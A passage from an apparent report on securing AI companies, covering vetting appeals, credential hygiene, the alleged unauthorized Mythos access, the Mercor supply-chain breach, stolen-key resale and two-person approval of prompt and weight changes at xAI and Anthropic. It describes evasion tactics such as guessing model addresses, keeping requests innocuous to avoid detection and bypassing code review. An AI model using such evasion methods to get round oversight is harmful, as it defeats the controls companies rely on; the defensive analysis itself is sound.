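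Accepting different evidence helps small applicants more than lowering the standard. Anthropic lets a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation instead offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent redacted report or client reference. An applicant who qualifies for a lower tier can start work there while their application for a higher one is reviewed. A university could vouch for a small laboratory and take responsibility for overseeing it.

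An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision, and the company should set a deadline for answering it. The refusal should name the kind of evidence that was missing, such as proof of employment, without revealing how the company detects forgeries. Reviewers should not hold earlier blocked prompts against an applicant, since Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation of its policy.

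Identity documents can also support an appeal. NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data* reports that Anthropic introduced ID checks in July 2026 so that users flagged for possible fraud could appeal instead of losing their accounts. Vineet Kumar, a security expert quoted there, warned that collecting IDs and facial data creates new privacy and security risks. A company can reduce these risks by recording the result of the check and deleting the documents as soon as the law allows.

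Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to those who have found better evidence but also gives impostors more chances. An impostor with an independent 2% chance of approval each time would have a 65% chance of at least one success in 52 weekly attempts (1 − 0.98^52). Reviewers should therefore see every earlier application from the same person or institution and ask what has changed since the last one.

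## Managing passwords, session tokens and API keys

After an employee recovers an account or an outside researcher passes vetting, the company gives them a credential, and most systems then check only that credential. Anyone who copies it bypasses the earlier checks. The outsiders who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026 reportedly used a contractor's access, and criminals have run up bills of nearly a million dollars on other companies' keys.

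### How a credential is issued, copied and cancelled

Engineers call passwords, tokens and keys "secrets". In SE Radio's *Dwayne McDaniel on the Engineering Challenges of Secrets Management* (2026), McDaniel defines a secret as anything that can be written as plain text and grants access when used. An attacker can copy a secret without removing the original, so the owner may not notice the theft.

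| Credential | How the owner gets it | How a thief copies it | How the company cancels it | What may survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The owner chooses it, or the help desk sets a temporary one | Fake login page, malware, a password reused from an old leak | Resets it | Sessions already open, unless the reset also ends them |
| Session token | The service creates it after a login, and the browser stores it | Malware on the computer, or a fake page that relays the login | Ends the session on the server | Sessions that other applications opened through the same single sign-on |
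| API key | A member creates it in a console and pastes it into a program's settings | Public code, configuration files, logs, chat messages | Deletes it at the provider | Keys and accounts the thief created with it |

A server can check whether a credential is valid but not who is presenting it. Someone who steals a credential therefore gets the owner's permissions, and the log records the owner's name. The only signs of theft may be an unusual location, device, hour or volume of requests, and a careful thief keeps those ordinary too. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), which reports findings by Google's threat analysts and Mandiant, describes a group that collected keys from public code and tested them with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts.

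Attackers can get past multi-factor authentication without a phishing kit by tricking users into handing over a live access token. One group that Google's analysts followed ran a fake sign-up page for a community of AI users, where visitors pasted in data that contained such a token.

### What shared accounts hide

A shared account, like a stolen credential, makes it hard to tell who did what, even when everyone using it is honest. Suppose eight contractors at the example company use one login to test models. If somebody downloads customers' conversations at night, the log identifies only the account, and the investigator has eight suspects, plus anyone they gave the password to. Unusual behaviour is also harder to detect, because eight people working different hours on different machines have no normal pattern.

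When a contractor leaves, the company has to change the shared password and give the new one to the remaining seven. With individual accounts, it could close one without affecting anyone else. If each contractor stays a year on average, the shared password has to change about eight times a year, and a busy manager will be tempted to put off a change until the next departure. The shared second factor causes similar trouble, since it is usually kept on one person's phone or in a chat channel.

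If a supplier's product offers only one administrator login, the company can keep the password in a vault that records who takes it out and changes the password after each use. The vault's record can't show who did what if two people had the password at once.

### The Mythos case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations because the model was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports 12 named launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations.

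Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one anonymous person familiar with the matter and on documentation it had viewed. According to The Next Web, the group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

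Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* quotes Bloomberg's description of how a group gained access to the model. The group collects information about unreleased models on the chat service Discord. One person had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work for a company that Bloomberg did not name. The group then guessed Mythos's online location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. Bloomberg's source said details of this format had come out in a breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to AI companies. The source also said the group had kept to harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, to avoid detection.

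Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* adds that the company had so far found no breach outside that environment. The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* notes that Anthropic had not said how widely the group had used the model or for how long.

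| Point | Who says so | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic investigated a report of access through a supplier | Anthropic, to CBS News | Confirmed |
| Outsiders used Mythos | Bloomberg, from its source, documentation and a demonstration | Well supported, though Anthropic's statement did not confirm it |
| Access began on 7 April and had not ended by 21 April | Bloomberg's source | Alleged |
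| The group combined a contractor's permission with a guessed address | Bloomberg's source | Alleged; Anthropic's mention of a supplier fits it |
| The address format came from the Mercor breach | Bloomberg's source | Alleged |
| The group could use other unreleased Anthropic models | Bloomberg's source | Alleged |
| Anthropic's own systems were unaffected | Anthropic | The company's early finding, before its investigation ended |

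Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* also says that the outsiders exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to suppliers who test security. The other articles about Bloomberg's report don't mention this, and Anthropic has not confirmed it, so the case is poor evidence about shared accounts. It is also unclear how the others came to use the contractor's access. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the contractor gave colleagues access to the model. If so, the contractor misused legitimate access and nobody had to steal anything.

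In either version of events, the credential seems to have worked for a model its holder wasn't approved to use, once the holder knew the address. This is an inference, because none of the reports describes the exact permissions. An address can't serve as a secret if it follows a pattern that many contractors have seen. The remedy would be to grant permission for each model by name and check it at every request, so that someone who guesses an address correctly is still refused.

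Hart, in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, argues that Anthropic should have anticipated the guess because the Mercor breach was already public. He also asks why a reporter uncovered the access before Anthropic did, when the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik says the company can log and track use of its models. In Anthropic's defence, the requests looked innocent, and a security chief quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* estimates that thousands of people probably had legitimate access through the approved companies. But even without recognising suspicious prompts, Anthropic could probably have exposed the group by checking each day that every account using Mythos was approved for it, unless the group was using an approved account.

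### How Mercor lost its data

Mercor's breach also began with a credential. BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* traces it to late March 2026, when a group called TeamPCP broke into Trivy, a tool that scans software for flaws. From there, the group obtained the token for publishing new versions of LiteLLM, a free program that connects applications to AI models. It then published two versions of LiteLLM containing malware that collected cloud credentials, AI keys and other secrets from the machines that installed them.

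Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data and offered it for auction. Meta suspended its work with Mercor.

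Mercor confirmed the breach, but reports that it exposed customers' datasets and information about their secret projects are unconfirmed, according to OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. Bloomberg's source supports those reports, since the details used to find Mythos would be information of that kind. After a supplier is breached, a company should replace every credential the supplier held and assume that outsiders now know the company's naming patterns and internal addresses.

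### Keys published by mistake

Programmers expose many keys themselves by publishing code that contains them. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from the secret-scanning vendor GitGuardian, counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* puts the total number of new secrets GitGuardian found in public GitHub code at 28.65 million, so those for AI services made up about 4%. GitGuardian's count excludes keys leaked through private channels and doesn't show how many of the published keys thieves used.

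AI coding tools may be making leaks more common. daily.dev's *GitGuardian reports an 81% surge of AI service leaks* gives a leak rate of 3.2% for code changes made with Anthropic's Claude Code, compared with 1.5% overall. This doesn't show that the tool causes the leaks, because its users and the programs they write may differ from the rest.

Two leaks in 2025 exposed xAI API keys. Krebs on Security reported in May that an xAI employee had published a key on GitHub that gave access to unreleased versions of Grok and to models apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla. A scanning firm had emailed the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. In July, an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published another key, which gave access to more than four dozen xAI models. He removed the code after a researcher warned him, but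 the key still worked.

In the first case, the warning apparently reached only the person who had made the mistake. In the second, somebody removed the public copy without cancelling the key, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. Such delays are common. According to daily.dev's summary, 64% of the valid secrets that leaked in 2022 had still not been revoked in 2026.

### The trade in stolen model access

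Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' keys to generate illicit content, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In December it sued ten unnamed people in federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) then named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the network Storm-2139.

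According to Microsoft, the network's creators wrote the tools, its providers adapted and sold them, and its users made the images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The keys came from public websites where customers had exposed them. The tools included a relay server, which holds stolen keys and forwards subscribers' requests to the model. Microsoft's amended complaint alleges that one defendant's relay used what appeared to be stolen Google keys. An informant told Microsoft's lawyers that one relay had more than 3,500 users. Nobody has verified this, and several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame one another.

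By 2026 the trade in stolen access to AI models had grown and specialised. The Google and Mandiant findings reported by Help Net Security describe one set of criminals who break into companies and another who pool the stolen access and sell subscriptions to it. A service called Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, while a legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have to sell about 16,700 monthly subscriptions to bring in that much, so the victim can lose far more than the thief gains.

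A marketplace that researchers found in January 2026 resold access to more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% off, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, mentions discounts of up to 97% and sellers who replace blocked accounts for free. These sellers therefore lose little when one key is cancelled if they have others in stock.

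Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) describes an automated hacking tool that runs on API keys its buyers paste in. When a key is stolen, its owner pays for attacks on other organisations, and the provider's records tie those attacks to the owner's account.

### Finding the keys and giving each an owner

A company can't shorten a key's lifetime, limit its use or cancel it without knowing the key exists, so it first has to find its keys. Staff export the list of live keys from every provider's console, then search code, configuration files, logs and chat for keys in use. A key that appears in the exported lists or the search results, but not both, needs an explanation. The search should cover private code as thoroughly as public code, since daily.dev reports that internal repositories are six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets.

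The search should include cloud accounts where nobody uses AI, because in several of Mandiant's cases intruders used stolen keys to turn on AI services that had been off. A company can block those services centrally in accounts that don't need them and alert someone if the setting changes.

Each key then gets a named owner who knows what would break without it. The owner is a person rather than a team, because a warning sent to a team can wait until someone picks it up. The example company has 1,000 keys and 400 employees, an average of 2.5 keys per employee, though a few engineers would have dozens. When an owner leaves, the key passes to a named successor or stops working. Staff can disable an unclaimed key for two weeks before deleting it, so they can restore it quickly if a forgotten program needs it.

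Shared accounts are the next problem to fix, because a key registered to a shared login still has no individual owner. Each program should have its own service account, so that cancelling one account doesn't stop the other programs.

### Narrowing what a key can do and spend

The customer assistant needs a key that can call one model in one project, not one that can also create keys, read files or use unreleased models. OpenAI's user-owned keys start with full permissions, so someone has to remove the ones the assistant doesn't need. A template for new keys is more reliable than a reminder to staff. Some providers can also limit a key to particular network addresses, which stops a thief who copies the key from public code but not an intruder who sends requests from inside the company's cloud.

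Some companies keep their model providers' API keys in a gateway, a program that receives requests from staff and forwards them to the models. The company can then set limits and cancel access in one place, but a flaw in the gateway affects every user. Mandiant found that an attacker had used a flaw in a LiteLLM gateway to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials.

A spending cap limits the damage when other controls fail. Staff should find out whether a provider's "limit" blocks further requests or only sends an email. At the rate of the Jet Night theft, taking an hour to respond to that email would cost about $125,000. In IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, Crystal Morin of the security firm Sysdig says that a thief using two billion tokens a day may show up as a spike, but more modest use may go unnoticed. Resellers exploit this by spreading requests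 over many accounts. One relay that Sysdig examined held 55 keys for DeepSeek's models alone, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*.

The example company should therefore cap spending on its whole account as well as on each key. If each key is capped at $200 a day, 1,000 keys could together run up charges of $200,000 a day. But when spending is capped, a thief who uses up the allowance also shuts down the customer assistant. If live services and experiments have separate keys and allowances, a leak in one won't stop the other.

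### How much a shorter lifetime helps

Suppose 10 of the example company's 1,000 keys leak in a year and nobody notices. If each key leaks at a random point in its lifetime, it has on average half that lifetime left. The exposure in key-days is the number of leaked keys multiplied by the average number of days each keeps working after the leak.

- With one-year keys, it is 10 × 365 ÷ 2, or 1,825 key-days.
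- With one-day keys, it is 10 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5 key-days.

The comparison changes if the company discovers leaks quickly. The last column below assumes that it cancels each leaked key after seven days, unless the key has already expired.

| Key lifetime | Exposure if nobody notices | Exposure if the company cancels after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1,825 key-days | About 69 |
| 90 days | 450 key-days | About 67 |
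| One day | 5 key-days | 5 |

Replacing keys every 90 days cuts unnoticed exposure by three-quarters. A company that reliably finds leaks within a week gains almost nothing from this, but one-day keys still help it a great deal. With the $200 daily cap, thieves could spend up to $365,000 on the ten one-year keys if nobody noticed, but at most $2,000 on one-day keys.

The sum treats every day of exposure as equally harmful, but a thief may need only hours. A one-day key without a cap is still worth stealing. If such keys leaked at random times, two in three would have at least eight hours left, enough for a theft on the scale of the Jet Night case. Thieves are also getting faster. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that one attacker's agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours.

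A larger weakness is how programs renew their keys. A program with a one-day key needs a way to get the next one, and often uses a second credential that lasts much longer. Whoever steals that credential can keep fetching new keys. If one of the ten leaks involves a renewal credential with a one-year life, the expected exposure rises from 5 to 187 key-days. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes one group that tried to create more keys after stealing the first, and another attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around usage limits. Short lifetimes didn't hinder the second attacker, who could issue new credentials.

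Where possible, the cloud platform should issue temporary credentials directly to the program, using its record of which program is running on which machine. This way, no renewal secret sits in a file for someone to copy. An intruder who takes over the machine can still request credentials, but only until the company shuts them out. Very few accounts should have permission to create keys, and the supposed owner of every new key should receive a notice.

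Short lifetimes also do little about a leak that repeats. If a program writes each new key into a log that outsiders can read, a thief can collect a fresh one every day. Daily renewal would also take the example company from 1,000 renewals a year to 365,000, and if the renewal system failed for a day, every program would stop. Programs should therefore renew well before expiry, and the company should move its most powerful keys to daily renewal first.

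### Sessions, scans and revocation

People's logins need a different defence from programs' keys. When a session is bound to a device, the computer creates a private key in a protected chip and periodically proves that it still has the key. A thief can copy the session token to another machine, but the session soon fails there because the key can't be copied from the chip. Binding would have made the tokens from the fake sign-up page much less useful, if the service supported it.

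Binding a session to a device doesn't stop malware that acts through the owner's own computer, or an impostor whose device the help desk has registered. Many applications also don't support binding. For those, the company can shorten sessions and require a new login before anyone changes a prompt or creates a key, though users will find this somewhat annoying.

Scanning for keys works best before code is published. A check on the programmer's machine or in the repository can reject a change that contains a key, although it may miss unfamiliar formats. GitHub's filter is more likely to miss keys from newer AI vendors, according to GitGuardian. Scans of public code, including employees' personal repositories, catch some of the keys that earlier checks miss. GitGuardian's free alerts go to the person who published the key, as happened at xAI, so the company needs its own scans that notify the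 key's owner and the security team at the same time.

After a key leaks, its owner cancels it before cleaning up the code. If a live service depends on the key, the owner may prefer to issue a replacement first, which keeps the service running but gives the thief more time. A sensible rule is to cancel administrators' keys at once, even if that interrupts service, and to allow 15 minutes to replace a capped key with narrow permissions. Staff then look for anything the thief created with the old key. In one of Mandiant's cases, an intruder left an account disguised as an internal tool for reducing bills.

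### Contractors and single sign-on

Contractors often work under another employer's rules, on computers the company doesn't manage, so individual accounts, narrow permissions and an end date matter most for them. Each account should name the person and the models they may use, and expire with the contract unless a sponsor inside the company renews it. Of these limits, a separate permission for each model comes closest to what seems to have been missing in the Mythos case. Even vetted contractors need these limits, because an honest person can still lose a token.

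With single sign-on, the first priorities are binding sessions and ending them quickly, because one session opens many services, as Hacktron's takeover of OpenAI employees' accounts demonstrated. When a company closes someone's central login, applications the person has already opened may keep their own sessions for hours or days, and API keys the person created may keep working indefinitely. The company can measure this by using a test account to log in to the prompt repository and the key-management page, creating a key, closing the central login, and timing how long the two sessions and the key remain usable.

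## Requiring approval for changes to prompts, safeguards and weights

Well-managed credentials keep most strangers out, but they don't stop an authorized administrator from making a harmful change, whether by mistake or on purpose. A company can guard against this by requiring a second person to approve changes, provided nobody can skip that step. Twice in 2025, someone changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok without such approval.

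### Two unapproved edits at xAI

In February, users of the social network X noticed that Grok's system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone to confirm it, thinking it would help. He said the employee came from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and that Musk, who owns xAI, was not involved. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out.

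Babuschkin thought the system was "working as it should" because xAI let users see the prompt. But users caught the edit only after it had taken effect, and apparently nothing had required the employee to ask a colleague first. Better knowledge of the company's culture would be a weak substitute for such a requirement.

The second edit came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions questions about HBO's name changes and a baseball player's salary. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI said that the edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's code review.

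xAI did not say who made the change, what the new text was or how it got past review. VentureBeat could not tell whether the motive was political, a grievance or a careless experiment. Some people suspected Musk, who had promoted similar claims about South Africa, but no evidence has emerged that he made the edit. Grok itself blamed a "rogue employee", which proves nothing, since, as *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* points out, a chatbot is not a reliable witness to its own instructions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a junior employee found a gap in the review process or a senior one overrode it, and the two would need different remedies.

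xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Two months later, on the evening of 7 July, Grok began posting antisemitic messages. According to xAI's explanation in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update to other code that fed into the bot had brought old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

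The July incident suggests that xAI only partly kept its promise to publish its prompts. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that an instruction xAI blamed for the posts did not appear in the published history, and he criticised xAI for updating that history by hand. Some of the later fixes did appear there (Willison, 2025). The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety, collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and dates the last update to December 2025. Either the prompts had not changed since then or xAI had stopped publishing the changes.

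Less is known about the other two promises. Sixteen hours is a long time for a company with a round-the-clock team, although the team may have reported the problem well before anyone acted. xAI has not described its new review checks in enough detail for outsiders to judge them.

### How software enforces approval

An administrator who can edit the live prompt can ignore a written policy, so the live system has to reject any edit that a second person has not approved. The procedure has seven steps.

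1. Propose. The author submits the new text and the reason for it. No one's ordinary account can edit the live prompt directly.

2. Show the exact difference. The software marks every added and removed word, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the author's description. It should compare the complete text the model will receive. At xAI in July, the fault lay in other code, and a comparison of the prompt file alone might have shown nothing.

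3. Approve. The software picks a reviewer from another team, because an author who can choose will tend to choose a friend. It rejects approvals from the author's other accounts and from any AI agent working for the author. If the author changes the text afterwards, the approval lapses.

4. Sign. The software computes a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code that changes if any character changes, and signs it with a key that neither person holds. The live system loads only signed prompts. This stops a thief who has stolen the deployment program's credential.

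5. Release gradually. The new prompt goes first to a small share of conversations. If the example company has 100,000 conversations a day, a 1% release lasting an hour covers about 42. That is enough to expose a fault like the one in May, which affected many unrelated answers. A fault that affects one conversation in a thousand would have only a 4% chance of appearing.

6. Record. A log that administrators cannot alter keeps the text, the reason, both names and the times.

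7. Reverse. The last approved version stays ready, and one person can restore it.

Someone usually has the power to switch off the two-person approval rule, and that person can still make changes alone. Changes to the rule, the list of reviewers and the signing key therefore need two people's approval as well. A company can test this in an afternoon by having an administrator try to publish a harmless edit without a reviewer, then try to disable the rule alone. Both attempts should fail.

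The same procedure works for safeguards such as filter thresholds and monitoring settings, but only on the systems it covers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes platforms for outside contractors that ran without the blocking filters Anthropic uses against biological misuse. A few contractors there also exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. Anthropic has confirmed this, and it is probably the same leak that Bloomberg reported in April. Reviewing every filter change on the main product would not have helped, because the filters were off on the contractor platforms. The defender's list of channels should therefore include every place where the model runs and name who approved the settings there.

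### What Anthropic says it applies to weights

A reviewer can read a changed prompt, but model weights contain far too many numbers to inspect. For a change to weights, the reviewer has to judge the reason for the request and the supporting evidence, such as test results and the file's cryptographic hash. Approval also has to come before anyone gets access to the weights, since nobody can undo the copying of a file.

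Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends that no one have permanent access to the most critical systems. Staff would instead ask a co-worker for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic says major technology companies already use this arrangement widely and that even small AI companies can afford it.

When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* listed two-person authorisation for access to weights among more than 100 controls. According to its risk report of February 2026, a second employee must approve requests for access to weights and other sensitive resources, users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold weights. If someone approves a bad request, the login and device controls and the limit on how fast data can leave the network may still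 slow or expose a theft.

Anthropic also says the controls are not meant to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have permanent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These are the people whose requests the second employee reviews. Two-person approval presumably still makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it is enough to stop them.

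An earlier critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, points out that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic sells its models through all three companies' clouds, and its internal approval rule can't bind a cloud provider's administrators. The contract with the provider therefore has to require an equivalent rule, and Anthropic has to find a way to verify that the provider follows it.

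Someone could swap or alter a model's weights as well as steal them. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for legislation, would treat deliberate, malicious and unauthorised modification of weights as a critical safety incident. Detecting such changes requires a way to tell which weights are running. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all its internal model traffic, and the signing has so far exposed one harmless glitch. If the prototype proves reliable, it would serve the same purpose for weights as the signature in step 4 does for prompts.

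### What a second person is worth

Suppose a company has 20 administrators, each with a 0.5% chance per year of making a harmful change. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − 0.995^20, or about 9.5%. If every change also needs approval from a reviewer, who wrongly approves one harmful change in ten, each administrator's chance of getting a harmful change through falls to 0.05%, and the company's overall chance falls to 1 − 0.9995^20, or about 1%.

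This result depends on the reviewer judging each change independently of its author. The table shows what happens when that assumption fails.

| Situation | Harmful changes the reviewer approves | Chance of at least one a year |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | 10% | 1.0% |
| Collusion: one time in five, the reviewer is working with the author | 28% | 2.8% |
| Habit: the reviewer barely reads the changes | 50% | 4.9% |
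| Pressure: a superior wants every one of the changes | 90% | 8.6% |
| No review | 100% | 9.5% |

Collusion includes one thief controlling two administrators' accounts. Assigning reviewers at random helps, because an author with one accomplice among 19 colleagues would usually get someone else. This fails if the author can withdraw a proposal and resubmit it until the accomplice is assigned, so any resubmission should go to the original reviewer.

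It is harder to prevent reviewers from approving changes out of habit. Suppose the company makes 1,500 changes a year. On the assumptions above, its administrators propose a harmful one about once in ten years, so reviewers see one among 15,000. Hardly anyone stays alert at that rate. The company can plant test changes that ought to be rejected and count how many the reviewers approve. If they approve two out of 20, the best estimate of their error rate on such tests is 10%, but with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Testing has to continue for years before the estimate is precise enough to be useful. Making changes smaller and requiring fewer trivial reviews will probably help more than testing.

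Requiring a second person's approval may add almost no protection if that person is under pressure from a superior. Adding another reviewer who answers to the same superior doesn't help either. Two reviewers who judge independently would cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, but it stays near 8.6% if both are afraid of the same person. At least one reviewer should report to someone else, and reviewers should not have to defend a refusal in writing to the person who wanted the change.

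At 15 minutes each and $100 an hour, 1,500 reviews also cost $37,500 a year. They prevent 0.09 harmful changes a year, so preventing one costs about $420,000. That is worth paying for the live prompt, the safeguards and the weights, where one bad change could cost far more. It may not be worth paying for an internal test system, and exempting such systems also leaves reviewers with fewer changes to approve without proper checking.

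### Urgent fixes and emergency access

One objection to requiring approval is that it slows down urgent safety fixes. If a chatbot starts giving dangerous advice at three in the morning, more users will see it while staff look for a reviewer.

However, approval is often a small part of the delay. In July 2025 Grok's faulty update was live for 16 hours, and an on-call reviewer who answered within 15 minutes would have added less than 2% to that. Hasty fixes also fail, and Willison records that xAI had to add the words "even when asked" to one of its July corrections. A company also cannot let authors skip review whenever they believe a change improves safety, because the employee who made the February edit thought it would help too.

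A better answer is to let one person take the actions that return the system to a known state, such as restoring the last approved prompt, pausing the bot or switching off a feature. A second person must still approve new wording. Restoring an older prompt could undo a recent safety fix, so the software should offer only versions that are still approved. A malicious employee could also pause the bot as sabotage, but users would notice at once and a colleague could restart it.

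The company needs emergency ("break glass") access for when the approval system is down or no reviewer answers. Some of RAND's experts worried about this kind of access. If six people on an on-call rota could use it for any change, they would in effect have no reviewer, and the company's yearly chance of a harmful change would rise from 1% to about 3.6%. The rules below would keep most of the benefit of requiring approval. They are one reasonable design for the example company, not an established standard.

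- Only the person on call can use it, with a separate hardware key. Executives and lawyers are not on the rota. If the legal department needs data urgently, it asks the person on call.
- It lasts one hour, the same interval after which Anthropic makes privileged accounts log in again. An extension needs a second person.
- It allows changes to the live prompt and tighter safeguards. It does not allow anyone to copy weights, loosen filters, delete logs or alter the approval rule.
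- Opening it alerts the security team and a named manager outside the user's department, and the system records everything the user does.
- Someone who took no part reviews the record by the end of the next working day. If nobody approves the change by then, the system goes back to the last approved version, or pauses the feature if that version is unsafe.

The limits will occasionally get in the way of an honest engineer, for instance when a filter blocks emergency information users need and only a looser setting would help. The engineer then has to wake a colleague. The company should also count how often staff use emergency access. If they use it every week, the ordinary process is too slow and they have found a legitimate-looking way around it.

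### Restraining an owner or chief executive

Approval requirements do not stop a leader who has the authority to order the change. The May edit broke xAI's rules, but several later changes to Grok were apparently official. WBUR (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer then changed to low fertility rates. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* quotes a July 2025 post in which Musk said he had spent several hours trying to solve Grok's problems through the system prompt.

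An owner may legitimately change what a product says. But a leader can misuse this authority by making changes secretly, or in breach of the law or the company's public promises, with the help of staff who would refuse the same request from a colleague. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that AI companies secure themselves against insiders up to and including the chief executive, although its own controls did not extend that far in February 2026.

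A simple first step is to give executives no production access. A chief executive who wants a new prompt then has to file a request like anyone else, which creates a record and at least one witness. But a witness the executive can fire may not be much of a restraint. New Mexico's lawsuit against Musk and xAI, described in Anews' *Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok child sexual abuse material* (2026), alleges that they released Grok without adequate safeguards despite repeated warnings from employees. No court has ruled on this, and Musk said in January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek summary of American reporting, cites a former employee who said Musk was trying to loosen Grok's restraints because he regards safety as a kind of censorship. If these accounts are right, employees' objections made little difference.

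#### Public prompts

Publishing the prompt lets people outside the company see what its leaders have ordered. Users caught the February edit this way. The *New York Times* later applied xAI's past prompts to Grok and compared its answers to 41 political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By July 2025, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right and answers to about a third had moved to the left, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Having the old prompts made it easier for reporters to separate the effect of the instructions from that of a new model.

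Published prompts can also become evidence in court. Virginia sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026 over sexualised images made with Grok. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* quotes the complaint, which says that the published prompts told Grok to "assume good intent" and told it that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it acted promptly to tighten protections when people misused the tool. The case may discourage abuse by leaders, but it gives companies' lawyers a reason to advise against publishing prompts.

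Of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and xAI publish their system prompts. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its website and mobile apps and logs the changes, but it leaves out the descriptions of the model's tools, and the policy does not cover its API. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers asks signatories to include the system prompt in a report on each model, which is less useful for catching an edit made between reports.

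Publication also doesn't give anyone the power to stop a change. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes the criticism that followed when xAI openly told Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. And a leader can hide an instruction from readers of the published prompt by putting it in other code or training it into the weights. Publication works best if the release software posts each new prompt automatically, as Willison recommends, because keeping a change secret would then require visibly breaking the process.

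#### Outside audits and boards

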